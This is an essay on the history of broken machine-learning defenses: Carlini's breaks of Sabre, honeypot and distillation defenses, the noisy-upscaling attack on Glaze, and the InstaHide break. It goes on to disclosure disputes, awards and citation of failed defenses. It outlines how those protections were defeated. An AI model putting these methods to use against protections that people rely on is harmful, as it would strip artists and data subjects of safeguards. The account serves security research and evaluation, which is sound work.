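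A reader could have found both errors in the paper without running any code. The same was true of a defense at the previous year's symposium, whose authors reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other.

### Three breaks and two fixes

The breaks needed very little code. Sabre's evaluation code misapplied the approximate-gradient technique that had broken thermometer encoding, so the attack followed misleading gradients. Carlini removed the approximation by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

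By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras told him that their released code was incomplete, then released a new version with a component, absent from the paper, that rounded pixel values. This version lacked the approximate gradient it needed, and Carlini added one, again by changing one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes these attacks in more detail.

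Diallo and Patras defended the omission by saying that the missing details were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini had no complaint about bugs in a public release, but he objected that their position was inconsistent. He argued that if the rounding was unnecessary, the defense had already failed without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. His objection is convincing because anyone who built Sabre from the published description would have left out the rounding.

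After the second break, they told Carlini that the fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. He emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code, a description of the change or the place in the paper that covered it, but received none of these. He then appealed to the symposium's program chairs and exchanged several rounds of messages with them, but got nothing new. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, he published his blog post and the attack paper.

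The new code arrived in late May, about nine weeks after Carlini had shared the second attack. It changed about 300 lines of the repository, and the paper did not describe these changes either. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again. He wrote that he was tired of the saga and that there was nothing new to learn from the third break. He revised the attack paper once more on 1 July.

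Carlini took part in this correspondence and is the source for both sides of it. Diallo and Patras may have had reasons for the delay that he did not know or did not report. The technical results depend less on his account, because he published the edited lines for the first two breaks and anyone with the code can test them.

### Glaze: a break that people had to judge

The second dispute of 2024 involved some of the researchers behind the honeypot defense. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and other members of the Chicago group had built Glaze, a free tool for artists who fear that someone will train an image generator to copy their style. Before an artist posts a picture online, Glaze makes small changes to it that are meant to make a model trained on such pictures learn the wrong style. Glaze protects pictures rather than a classifier, so it isn't among the 44 defenses in the earlier tally, but its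 developers made a similar kind of claim. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the original figures as over 92% success in preventing mimicry under typical conditions and 85% against countermeasures.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramer, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a ready-made model that enlarges images and fills in detail. Glaze's developers had already tested a version that compressed the picture before enlarging it, and found that Glaze still worked. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the enlarging model had been trained on noisy pictures, not compressed ones, so they replaced the compression with noise.

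Proving that this worked took much more effort than making the change. Glaze's code was not public and its developers were unable to share it, so the team used the released Windows program without seeing the code. They also had no automatic test of success, because whether a picture copies an artist's style is a matter of opinion. Instead, they paid online workers to compare pictures from two generators, one trained on an artist's protected art and the other on the same artist's unprotected art. If the workers preferred the first generator's pictures half the time, the protection had made no difference.

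The study covered ten artists, with ten prompts for each, and three tools against five ways of copying. Five workers judged each pair for quality and five judged it for style. That comes to

$$
10\times 10\times 15\times 5\times 2=15{,}000
$$

judgments. With noisy upscaling, the typical (median) artist's rate was above 40% for every tool. Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to get around it. With a standard training script, workers preferred the copies made from Glazed art 30% of the time, whereas the developers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between the two training scripts.

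They would have preferred artists as judges, but most of the artists they approached did not want to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. A few artists did agree that the method had copied their styles. The results therefore show that ordinary viewers found the copies nearly as good, which matters commercially if those viewers buy art, but artists might notice differences that these viewers missed.

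The Glaze Project, which develops the tool, replied publicly and thanked the attackers for their rigorous testing and for sharing the results before publication. Its members wrote their own version of noisy upscaling and confirmed that it removed much of Glaze 1's protection and had some effect on Glaze 2.0. They added that the method often damaged the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The same day, they released Glaze 2.1 with changes aimed at this attack.

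The Glaze Project later updated its reply after the attackers sent their code, acknowledging that this code produced better pictures than the project's own version had. This weakens the point about damaged pictures. The user study weakens it too, since workers judged quality separately from style and the results for the two were close.

The two teams largely agree about the first version of Glaze. After their user study ended, Hönig and colleagues also tried their attack on version 2.0 and judged that version ineffective too. The Glaze Project claimed that version 2.1 was stronger and supported this with sample images, which are much weaker evidence than thousands of comparisons by people with no stake in the result.

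### Whether to wait before publishing

The sharper disagreement was about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The Glaze Project took the attackers to mean that no protection would be better than imperfect protection. It pointed out that antivirus scanners and spam filters are useful even though people get past them, and argued that artists understand the risk and will update their tools. Hönig and colleagues had argued more narrowly that an artist who trusts a weak tool may post work she would otherwise have held back, and that the tool cannot protect a picture once someone has downloaded it. The developers had conceded part of this on the Glaze Project's website, which says that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that future methods could leave previously protected art vulnerable.

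Carlini based his case for publishing quickly on the same fact. He distinguishes flaws that a developer can patch from flaws that nobody can. If a website has a bug, its owner can fix it for everyone at once, so the person who finds it should keep quiet until then. He gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed training data. If someone breaks a cipher, every encrypted file that an attacker has already copied is permanently exposed, and waiting to publish only increases the number of such files. He put Glaze in the second group. His team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but did not think it made sense to wait for a patch.

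This argument is good for pictures already online but less complete for those artists had yet to post. A new version could protect those pictures, at least for a while, and the developers had one ready by the time they replied. Publication also gave would-be copyists a working method. Hönig and colleagues countered that the method used only existing tools and that even unskilled copyists could have found it earlier, but they did not show that any had. Still, delay would have left artists relying on a tool that its developers now knew was weak, and the attackers could not warn artists convincingly without showing some evidence.

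The argument also became personal. In June 2024, someone forwarded Carlini messages Zhao had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini understood Zhao to mean that Carlini did not care about people or about improving security, and said Zhao had written much the same a year before. In a blog post replying to the messages, *Why I attack*, Carlini conceded that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but said he also works to limit the harm his papers might do. He guessed that Zhao was unhappy with him for breaking several of the group's defenses. In 2020, Zhao and his coauthors had thanked Carlini in print for breaking the honeypot defense. Carlini chose which messages to show, so his post is not a neutral record of what Zhao meant.

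### Where the hours go

In all three cases, the technical idea took little of the work. Carlini needed 13 minutes for the first honeypot break once his tools were ready. He broke Sabre with single-line edits and then waited nine weeks for code that failed in the same way. Noisy upscaling replaced one step of a known method, and showing that it worked took 15,000 judgments. Developers could remove some of this work by releasing complete code, as Shan and colleagues did for Carlini before their paper appeared.

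Nearly all of these figures come from Carlini, who wrote in 2024 that he had spent almost a quarter of his life breaking such defenses. He thinks people greatly overestimate the difficulty and that breaking a defense is often mechanical. The honeypot session supports him to some extent, because he started recording before he had seen the code, so he could not have known how it would go. But he might not have posted the recording if he had failed.

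Other researchers' results suggest that the work is harder for them. According to Carlini, ten of the thirteen defense papers in the 2020 study already included an adaptive attack by the defense's own authors. Those authors knew their methods better than anyone and had months to test them, but they all missed what his team later found. Lack of skill may not be the only reason. Carlini pointed out that someone who has spent six months building a defense has little to gain from breaking it. But Shan and colleagues did try to break their own system with the formula that later worked for Carlini, and they failed. For someone new to this work, two and a half hours is probably far too low an estimate.

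## What recognition the work earned

Researchers who break defenses have received recognition, including top awards in machine learning and security. The awards went to papers that also contained a new attack method or a lesson about many defenses. Papers that only showed that one defense failed mostly remained unreviewed preprints, even when the defense had passed peer review at a leading conference.

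### Awards and outlets

The 2018 study of nine ICLR defenses won a best paper award at ICML. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) wrote that the award gave the team a second talk at the conference, which he spent entirely on advice about testing defenses. He and eight coauthors expanded that advice into the 2019 guide.

Carlini's publication list, which runs to 2024, marks ten papers with an award, counting one runner-up and one finalist. Three of the ten broke published defenses against adversarial examples: a 2017 paper on defensive distillation, the study of ten detection methods (the finalist) and the ICLR study. Most of the others attacked something else, such as speech recognition or commercial language models. The list shows no award for a paper of this kind after 2018, including the study of thirteen defenses. Ten papers are too few to establish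 a trend, but reviewers may well have found the lesson less striking the third time.

The list also allows a closer comparison, because Carlini and his coauthors sometimes wrote both a narrow paper about a defense and a broader related paper.

| Defense | Paper about its failure alone | Related paper with a wider aim |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Preprint, 2016 | Three general attacks: IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2017, Best Student Paper |
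| MagNet and "Efficient Defenses" | Preprint, 2017 | None |
| Two defenses from CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference | Workshop paper, 2018 | Study of nine ICLR defenses: ICML 2018, Best Paper |
| Honeypots | Preprint, 2020 | New attack on four detectors: ICLR 2022 |
| Sabre | Preprint and blog post, 2024 | None |

Defensive distillation is the clearest case because Carlini and Wagner broke it twice. The defense trains a network on another network's confidence scores, and its developers had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In their 2016 preprint, Carlini and Wagner showed that a network trained this way was no more resistant to attack than an unprotected one. In their 2017 paper, they reached the same conclusion with three new attack algorithms, one for each common way of measuring the change to an image, and all three succeeded every time. Since the preprint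 had already made the defense's failure public, the prize-winning 2017 paper's new contribution was the algorithms.

The two papers from 2018 differ in a similar way. The attackers developed new ways around gradient masking for the ICML study. Athalye and Carlini then used existing techniques to reduce the two CVPR defenses to 0% accuracy. The second result was just as damaging for anyone relying on those defenses, but it appeared at a workshop.

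None of this proves that conferences reject narrow breaks. Carlini wrote in 2020 that he typically writes a short paper, posts it online and moves on, so he may never have submitted most of these papers. By then he had a job at Google and a long record of publications. A doctoral student who needs reviewed papers to graduate would find this habit much harder to keep up, and would have good reason to work on something else.

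A critique of an award-winning paper may still lack a peer-reviewed publication. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper Award to Dong and colleagues, who claimed that training on a small synthetic summary of a dataset greatly improved the privacy of the people in it. Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr responded with a preprint that described major flaws in both the experiments and the theory, and pointed to earlier results in which an established privacy method gave better accuracy and leaked less. Their correction had no reviewed publication. This case concerns privacy rather than adversarial examples, but the mismatch in recognition is familiar.

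### Citations to the attack method

Citations also go to the general method. *Nicholas Carlini*, an undated page on the researcher-ranking site Academic Influence, lists 5,940 citations for the 2017 distillation paper. Awan, in course slides named after the paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, calls it the most cited security paper of all time, based on an online ranking.

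Some reviewers at the European Symposium on Security and Privacy had criticized the paper. One found "no real insights" in it, another complained of "very limited contributions", and one objected that it was not a security paper at all. Awan takes these quotations from Carlini (2022), *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, where he also discusses what the paper got right, starting with its use of gradient descent. Carlini chose which remarks to repeat, so they are probably among the harshest. The paper still went on to win its award at the IEEE symposium, so reviewers disagreed about how much it contributed.

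The 5,940 citations are a poor measure of how much credit the break itself earned. Carlini and Wagner hoped later researchers would use their attacks as a benchmark. A team that does so cites the paper whether or not it cares about distillation. It may even cite the paper while reporting that its own defense survived the attack, the sort of claim that other attackers later overturned.

Citation counts can also understate what a narrow break achieves. Someone who reads the MagNet preprint and decides not to use MagNet has benefited from the preprint but has no reason to cite it. If a break persuades everyone to abandon a defense, researchers stop writing the papers on that defense that would naturally cite the break. A low count could therefore mean either that few people noticed the break or that it was widely accepted.

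### Reviewers on the thirteen-defense study

The 2020 study by Tramer and colleagues consisted almost entirely of breaks of published defenses. In the public reviews, all three NeurIPS reviewers accepted that the results were correct but disagreed about how valuable they were.

The third reviewer had the strongest doubts. This reviewer wrote that other researchers had already shown that defenses fail against better attacks, and that the team had broken most of the thirteen with known techniques or by adjusting the settings of existing attacks. The reviewer concluded that "the technical part is not novel" and asked how many of the defenses had needed a custom attack, since AutoAttack might have broken the ones that failed once someone chose better settings. The first reviewer wanted the team to condense its findings into a few automated strategies that later researchers could follow.

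To save space, the third reviewer suggested keeping only the defenses that had produced a new idea. That might have made the paper more readable, but it would have weakened it as a check on the field, because readers could not have been sure that the team was not hiding failed attacks.

The second reviewer, who claimed long experience in security, cared less about new techniques and called the paper important because it exposed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences were accepting. The reviewer objected that "white-box" was too vague and said the team should have stated exactly what each attacker could see, such as gradients, scores or training data.

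Tramer and his coauthors replied that using existing techniques was a strength, because new ones would have wrongly suggested that defenders had lacked the means to test their own work. Defenders may have lacked the means in 2017 and 2018, but nearly all the papers in the new study claimed to include an adaptive attack, so the problem was how people used the tools they had.

The team also answered the point about AutoAttack. AutoAttack had left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy, and the team's own attack reduced that to almost zero. Five of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial examples. The hard part of attacking those was deciding what to optimize, which AutoAttack could not do. All thirteen papers had assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and the team had kept to each paper's limits on changes to the input.

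The reply helped. Reviewers' opinions of Tramer and colleagues' paper were mixed at first, according to the meta-review (the summary that accompanies the decision). After several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper had value "although being not perfect", and NeurIPS accepted it.

The team's reply on novelty is persuasive. If known tools can break a defense that its authors tested carefully, then the tests were at fault, and that is worth knowing. But the reply worked for a paper that covered thirteen defenses, offered practical guidance and classified the ways evaluations fail. Someone who had broken only one of those defenses with a known technique would have faced the same objection with much less to say in reply.

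### How InstaHide works, and how it failed

A dispute in a neighboring field shows a wider gap between the credit for a proposal and the credit for breaking it. InstaHide, a privacy scheme rather than a defense against adversarial examples, disguises private images so that someone else can train a model on them without seeing the originals. Hospitals, for instance, could train a model together without showing one another their patients' scans. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), all at Princeton University, presented the scheme at ICML in *InstaHide* and reported about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% extra computation.

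To disguise a private image $x_1$, InstaHide blends it with $k-1$ other images, two of which may be seen in a blend of four as coming from a large public collection. It then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels:

$$
\tilde{x}=\sigma\odot\big(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_kx_k\big).
$$

The weights $\lambda$ are random, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is a random pattern with a +1 or −1 for each pixel. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The designers conjectured that extracting information about the private images could take about $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the size of the public collection and $k$ is the number of images in each blend. With ten million public images and $k = 6$, that would be $10^{28}$ steps.

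The designers also released a challenge, asking attackers to recover 100 private images from 5,000 disguised pictures. They had disguised each private image 50 times, in blends of six.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it without searching through the public collection at all. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which undoes the sign flips:

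$$
|\tilde{x}|=\big|\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_kx_k\big|.
$$

If a blended pixel has the value −0.5, InstaHide publishes either 0.5 or −0.5. Both have an absolute value of 0.5, so flipping the sign conceals only the original sign. Carlini has shown that a picture of a cat still clearly shows a cat after this treatment.

The attackers then trained a neural network to detect whether two disguised pictures contained the same private image, and used it to sort the 5,000 pictures into groups, one for each original. Within a group, the private image stays the same while the images blended with it change, so the attackers could treat the other images as noise and solve for the private image. The whole process took about half a day on a graphics processor. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) put the cost at under $20.

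A second attack exploited the challenge's software. The program had chosen its random signs and weights with an ordinary random number generator, whose output anyone can reproduce from its starting value. The attackers searched the $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible starting values by brute force in roughly 100 hours of processor time, then reversed the disguise and recovered the images exactly. This was a mistake in the implementation, and the designers promised to fix it. Carlini pointed out that publishing absolute values instead of flipping signs would have permanently destroyed the sign information.

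### A prize awarded after the break

Carlini's team sent the designers a draft of its paper on 3 November 2020. The team submitted a solution to the challenge on 8 November, using the attack on the random number generator, and supplied the code two days later. The designers published a response and asked questions about the attack. By Carlini's account, they then did not reply to his 18 November question about the status of the solution or to the team's 30 November bug report. On 3 December the team sent a second solution that did not depend on the software flaw, and received a reply the next day.

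That same week, InstaHide took second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Schultz (2020) reported in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy and deep learning* that the award was worth $50,000 and that the competition drew 208 proposals from 26 countries.

Carlini called the award "a grave error" in his post of 5 December and complained that the designers had not withdrawn their entry. Two days later he added a correction saying the designers had told him that they gave the committee his team's paper, and that the committee made its decision with full knowledge of the attack. This largely clears the designers of hiding the problem, but it makes the committee's choice harder to explain. Carlini recalled that the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award admitted to not understanding how InstaHide was secure, but said that "it works nonetheless".

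The committee may have wanted to reward an original approach to an important problem, whatever its current weaknesses. The competition's stated purpose was to recognize "disruptive innovations", which is different from certifying their security. Schultz, writing for Princeton after the ceremony, quoted Arora describing InstaHide as "probably a first-cut solution" that other researchers should test, but did not mention that some already had.

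### The designers' case

InstaHide's designers had a serious case for continuing to work on it, arguing that no practical alternative existed. Encryption methods that allow computation on hidden data were far too slow for large models. Adding noise during training, the usual way to get a mathematical privacy guarantee, lowered accuracy so much that the designers knew of no model trained this way that scored above 75% on CIFAR-10.

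They also said that the challenge was an unusually demanding use of the defense. Its published data included 50 disguised versions of each image, but someone who first trained a model on public images could finish training with only ten and still reach 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By their account, Carlini's team conceded that its attack would probably not work in that case. In many applications, the disguised images would never become public, and the attacker would see only the updates that participants send to a shared model.

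Their argument about cost was weaker. They wrote that InstaHide was never meant to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", and that an attack needing hours on powerful computers to recover 100 images was not yet cost-effective. At Carlini's price of $20, however, each image costs about 20 cents to recover, which few patients would consider adequate protection for a medical scan.

Carlini accused the designers of changing the standard for judging their scheme, since the comparison with RSA appeared only after the scheme was broken. He also objected that they had never defined the privacy they were offering, so nobody could have disproved their claim until they released the challenge, four months after they began presenting the scheme. They proved that some images would be hard to recover, but did not establish whether ordinary photographs would be.

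The published attack paper answers part of the designers' defense. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed images almost perfectly from a single disguised version when the attacker knew which public images InstaHide had used. They report that this attack sometimes fails, and they could not use it on the challenge because its public images were secret. Still, the attack weakens the argument that publishing fewer versions is enough to protect the images. It did not cover the case where the attacker sees only updates to a shared model, and InstaHide's security in that case remained an open question.

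The designers received the Bell Labs Prize money, and the attackers published at the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in a paper that also proved limits on what any scheme of this type can achieve. They mentioned the prize when introducing their target, which helped to show why breaking it mattered. That year several of the attackers also broke NeuraCrypt, a similar scheme, solving its public challenge perfectly, and published that work at a workshop.

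The designers also acknowledged the attack publicly. In his February talk *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, Arora (2021) included it in his summary alongside InstaHide. Carlini praised the first author, a doctoral student, for careful experiments and excellent code, but objected to the idea and the award.

In 2013 Carlini had broken another prize-winning defense, kBouncer, a program meant to stop attackers from hijacking software by stringing together fragments of the software's own code. It had won $200,000 in Microsoft's Blue Hat competition. Carlini said he did not object to that award, because Microsoft gave it before he published the attack and because breaking kBouncer took some original research. He and Wagner described three new attack methods in a 2014 paper at USENIX Security, another leading conference. The two defenses brought in a total of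 $250,000. Top conferences accepted both breaks, but each included methods or theory that applied beyond its target.

### Counting attack and defense papers

Zhang (2026) seems to contradict this, arguing in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks too much. As evidence, Zhang labeled the works cited in 16 survey papers on AI security and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals (189 to 90) and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 to 297).

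Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to publish, partly because a defender must prove more, including that the method doesn't make the model slow or inaccurate. Zhang also says that an attack paper can count as new just for applying a known technique to a new target. The third NeurIPS reviewer objected that the thirteen-defense study did almost exactly this, so not every reviewer accepts that standard.

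The two accounts are compatible because Zhang's attack category is very broad. It covers any paper whose main contribution is to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. Tools that help people evade facial recognition count as attacks, although their users would call them protection. Most benchmarks go into a third category, which Zhang leaves out of the analysis. The attack category includes both the first attack on a new chatbot and a repeat test of a published defense, so the ratio would look the same even if security conferences welcomed new attacks and had no interest in checking old defenses.

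Nor does the ratio measure how reviewers treat the two kinds of paper. Let $s$ be the number of papers submitted, $r$ the share accepted and $c$ the share of accepted papers that the surveys cite, with subscripts for attack and defense. Then

$$
\frac{\text{attack papers counted}}{\text{defense papers counted}}=\frac{s_A}{s_D}\times\frac{r_A}{r_D}\times\frac{c_A}{c_D}.
$$

A result of 2.10 could occur because security conferences receive 2.10 times as many attack papers as defense papers and accept both at the same rate. It could also occur if they receive equal numbers of each and accept attack papers 2.10 times as often. Reviewers would be favoring attacks only in the second case.

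The ratio of attack papers to defense papers also depends heavily on which surveys are included. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 bibliographies contained 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. One survey, on attacks that use only a model's answers, supplied 172 of the attack papers and 5 of the defense papers. Without it, the ratio drops to 1.10. Another survey, on mathematically proven defenses, supplied 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Removing only that survey raises the ratio to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that the counts may reflect how survey authors present the field rather than everything it publishes.

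Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys and found an average ratio of 2.15. The survey closest to the defenses discussed so far, a 2020 survey of adversarial examples in object recognition by Serban, Poll and Visser, cited more defense papers (45) than attack papers (27).

Even a perfect count of this kind would miss many of the breaks discussed here. Zhang counts preprints separately, so the 2.10 figure for security venues excludes them. The short papers on MagNet and the honeypot defense were preprints.

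## How broken defenses went on being cited and used

Researchers rarely retract or amend a paper after the defense it proposed is broken. In an August 2020 talk about the study of thirteen defenses, Tramer estimated that about 40 white-box defenses had been publicly broken. He counted one paper whose authors had retracted it before publication and one whose authors had amended it on the preprint site arXiv. Someone who found one of the other defenses through a search engine would probably have seen the original claim with no warning that the defense had been broken.

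### Corrections to the original papers

The groups behind twelve of the thirteen defenses acknowledged privately to Tramer and colleagues that the attacks worked, but hardly any of them then changed the public record. Disagreement over the results does not explain why so few did.

Amending a preprint takes little effort, since arXiv lets authors post a new version at any time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which they posted on 14 November 2015 and last revised on 14 March 2016. Carlini and Wagner's first break of the defense came out in July 2016, so anyone who downloads the defense paper from arXiv today gets a text written before the break.

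Papernot and McDaniel responded to the attacks in 2017 with *Extending Defensive Distillation*, which changed the method to address its known limitations. Scientists often correct their work this way, but the correction helps only readers who know that the second paper exists.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa posted *Defense-GAN* to arXiv on 17 May 2018 and a second version the next day. Athalye and colleagues had already published their attack on it in February. The dates don't prove that the defenders ignored the attack, because a paper posted in May could discuss it. The attack worked on only 45% of images, so a retraction would not have been appropriate, and a sentence giving the lower accuracy would have been enough.

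Tramer's count is also rough and six years old, and it leaves out corrections made elsewhere. Shan and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged Carlini's attacks on their honeypot defense and amended it before publication, shortly after the talk. Tramer's count is good evidence that formal corrections were rare by mid-2020, but it does little to show that defenders were hiding their failures.

Authors may also avoid retraction because it can suggest misconduct. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) compared a list of retracted papers, most from outside computer science, with a large collection of research papers used to train language models. Of the 12,651 matches, 27% had retraction notices that mentioned errors or unreliable results, 22% paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or rigged peer review, 17% problems with images, 11% plagiarism, and 7% invented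 or altered data. A notice can give several reasons. Honest error is a common reason for retraction, but someone whose defense failed an unexpected attack may not want to be listed with people who invented their data.

*Position* (2025), a paper calling for machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, argues that readers can follow a dispute more easily when somebody has written a refutation. One of its examples concerns studies that miscalculated the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its authors knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct calculation would change the results. Broken defenses are usually better documented, because the attacker publishes a new accuracy figure. A refutations track would put more of these figures in peer-reviewed papers, but readers of the original paper would still need a way to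 find them.

### Two ways to count later citations

One can ask how much of a defense's citation record came after its break, and how many of those later papers told their readers about it. Suppose $n_{\text{before}}$ papers cite the defense before the break and $n_{\text{after}}$ cite it afterwards, and that $m$ of the later ones mention the break. Then

$$
L=\frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}+n_{\text{after}}},\qquad M=\frac{m}{n_{\text{after}}}.
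$$

If a hypothetical defense has 200 citing papers, 20 from before the break and 180 from after it, $L$ is 90%. If 45 of the 180 later papers mention the break, $M$ is 25%.

Both figures depend on choices that anyone counting carefully would have to state. A paper that came out a month after the break was probably finished before it, so it is unfair to fault the paper for not mentioning the break. One could leave out papers from the first six months. If 30 of the 180 later papers appeared in that period and 3 of those mentioned the break, $M$ would rise to 42 out of 150, or 28%.

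"Mention" also needs a definition. A paper might cite thermometer encoding in its introduction and the 2018 study in its methods section, as the source of an attack it borrowed, without connecting the two. A program that checks reference lists would count this as a mention, even though someone reading the introduction wouldn't learn that the defense failed. Counting only papers that say the defense failed is more useful, but someone has to read every citing paper to do it.

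That is probably one reason why there is no well-known figure for the whole field on either measure. Missing data can also be an obstacle. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes an attempt to count later citations to retracted papers inside its collection. The attempt failed because the collection had kept reference lists for only three of the 3,001 papers checked.

### What the dates show

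For defensive distillation, the dates alone suggest that the first measure, $L$, is at least 90%. The defense was first broken eight months after the paper was first posted, and researchers have had more than ten years since the break to cite it. For $L$ to be lower, more than a tenth of the paper's citations would have to come from those eight months, which would be very unusual for a paper that people kept citing for years.

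For the ICLR 2018 defenses, the window was shorter still. The 2018 study appeared in February, and the conference was at the end of April. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attack came shortly after the conference announced its accepted papers. The arXiv version of Defense-GAN did not exist until May, so every paper that cites that version must have come out after the break, and its $L$ is 100%. The figure for the work as a whole may be slightly lower, since ICLR makes submissions public during review and someone could have cited the submission before the break.

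These high values mainly reflect how quickly the attackers worked, and they aren't evidence that researchers don't care about breaks. A defense that fails within weeks will have an $L$ near 100% even if every later paper describes it as a failure. One that fails after five years might have an $L$ of 20%, even though everyone who cited it in the meantime believed a false claim.

The second measure, $M$, is also biased, and will make the field look less well informed than it is by an amount that is hard to estimate. Researchers who know that a defense is broken can cite the break without citing the defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing whether AI agents can break defenses, states that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, and in that sentence it cites five papers that report breaks but not the defenses themselves. A researcher who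 knows the history can likewise cite one multi-defense study instead of thirteen separate defense papers. She is then not counted for any of those defenses, while researchers who cite them without having heard of the break still are.

### Reasons for citing a broken defense

Authors cite failed defenses for different reasons, most of them harmless. The 2019 review cites seven of the ICLR 2018 defenses together to say that they relied on gradient masking and that attackers had circumvented them. A reader who had never heard of these defenses would learn accurately what had happened to them.

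Other citations are harder to classify. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says that most early defenses fell to small changes in the attack and that Carlini's group became known for brief rebuttals. As examples of these rebuttals, it cites a 2016 paper by Carlini and Wagner and a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. Papernot was first author of more than one paper that year, but if the citation is to defensive distillation, the text lists a defense among the papers that refute defenses. A program would then count this as a success because distillation is cited alongside its break, while a reader might conclude that Papernot was one of the attackers.

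*Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey of software tools, cites thermometer encoding, defensive distillation, feature squeezing and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks". Attackers had broken all four by then. Such a survey can reasonably cite a method just to identify the program that implements it, so the citations alone are not evidence that the survey recommended any of them.

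Toolkits have good reason to include failed defenses, because people who develop attacks need something to practice on and people who propose defenses need older ones to compare with theirs. But a user may see a defense in a menu and assume that it works. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started, sensibly addresses this in its documentation for thermometer encoding, which refers users to the 2018 study for the method's limitations. A warning there may do more good than one in a journal, because users read it when deciding whether to run the code.

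Researchers also reuse broken defenses as targets. *AutoAdvExBench* turned 51 defense implementations into test cases for AI agents. A defense that an expert has already broken is especially useful for this because the testers know that an attack exists.

A defense can also fail against one attacker and hold against a weaker one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested whether defenses that had failed against an adaptive attacker with full access still work against one who cannot see inside the model. It ran twelve attacks on nine recent defenses under the same assumptions about the attacker, since results from papers with different threat models can't be compared. Seven of the nine offered only a marginal improvement over a network with no defense. The right way to rescue a broken method, if it can be rescued, is to state a narrower claim like this one and test it.

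A citation is harmful when it presents a broken defense as working. None of the works above plainly does this, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a search for papers about failed defenses mostly finds papers that say the defenses failed. An author who believes that thermometer encoding works has no reason to use the word "broken", so a search for that word will miss her paper. Estimating $M$ would require reading a random sample from a complete list of the papers that cite a defense.

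### Broken defenses as baselines

New defenses need baselines, and a broken defense is a bad one. How it misleads depends on which figure the new paper uses. Thermometer encoding is a good example because the 2018 study tested the encoding alone, adversarial training alone, and the two together. Suppose a new defense has a true robust accuracy of 35% on the same task.

| Baseline | Robust accuracy used | How the new defense looks |
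|---|---|---|
| Encoding with adversarial training, as published | 80% | 45 points worse |
| Encoding with adversarial training, after the break | 30% | 5 points better |
| Encoding alone, after the break | 0% | 35 points better |
| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 12 points worse |

In the first row, an honest newcomer's defense is better than the old one, but a reviewer who trusts the published 80% would reject it. This gives her an unhealthy incentive to weaken her own evaluation until her figure goes up.

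The third row makes her defense look better than it is. She can truthfully report a gain of 35 points over a method from a leading conference, but the encoding alone gives no protection, so this only shows that her defense is better than no defense. Readers need the last row, which compares her method with one that survived the same attackers and shows that she has made no progress.

In a fifth case, which doesn't fit in the table, she might test both defenses with the same weak attack and measure 50% accuracy for the encoding and 60% for her own. This comparison could mislead even though the attack is the same. If her defense also masks its gradients, both true figures could be 0%, and the ten-point gain would only mean that hers hides the gradient better.

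Carlini and colleagues' rule that later papers should report the reduced figure solves the first problem. Two papers already mentioned come close to following it. The 2017 paper on detecting adversarial examples through noise reduction took its figures for earlier detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study, and *PuriDefense* ran its own attack on DISCO. Neither step guarantees a strong baseline. An author could follow the rule and still compare her method only with defenses reduced to 0%, so the comparison should also include the best method that nobody has broken.

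A researcher who wants to attack an older defense again will often find that she can't get it to run. *AutoAdvExBench* identified 211 diverse defense papers with public code but could reproduce only 40 code repositories, covering 46 papers. If the defense won't run, she can take the lower robustness figure from the paper that broke it, if there is one, but it is easier to copy the original figure from the defense paper she already has open.

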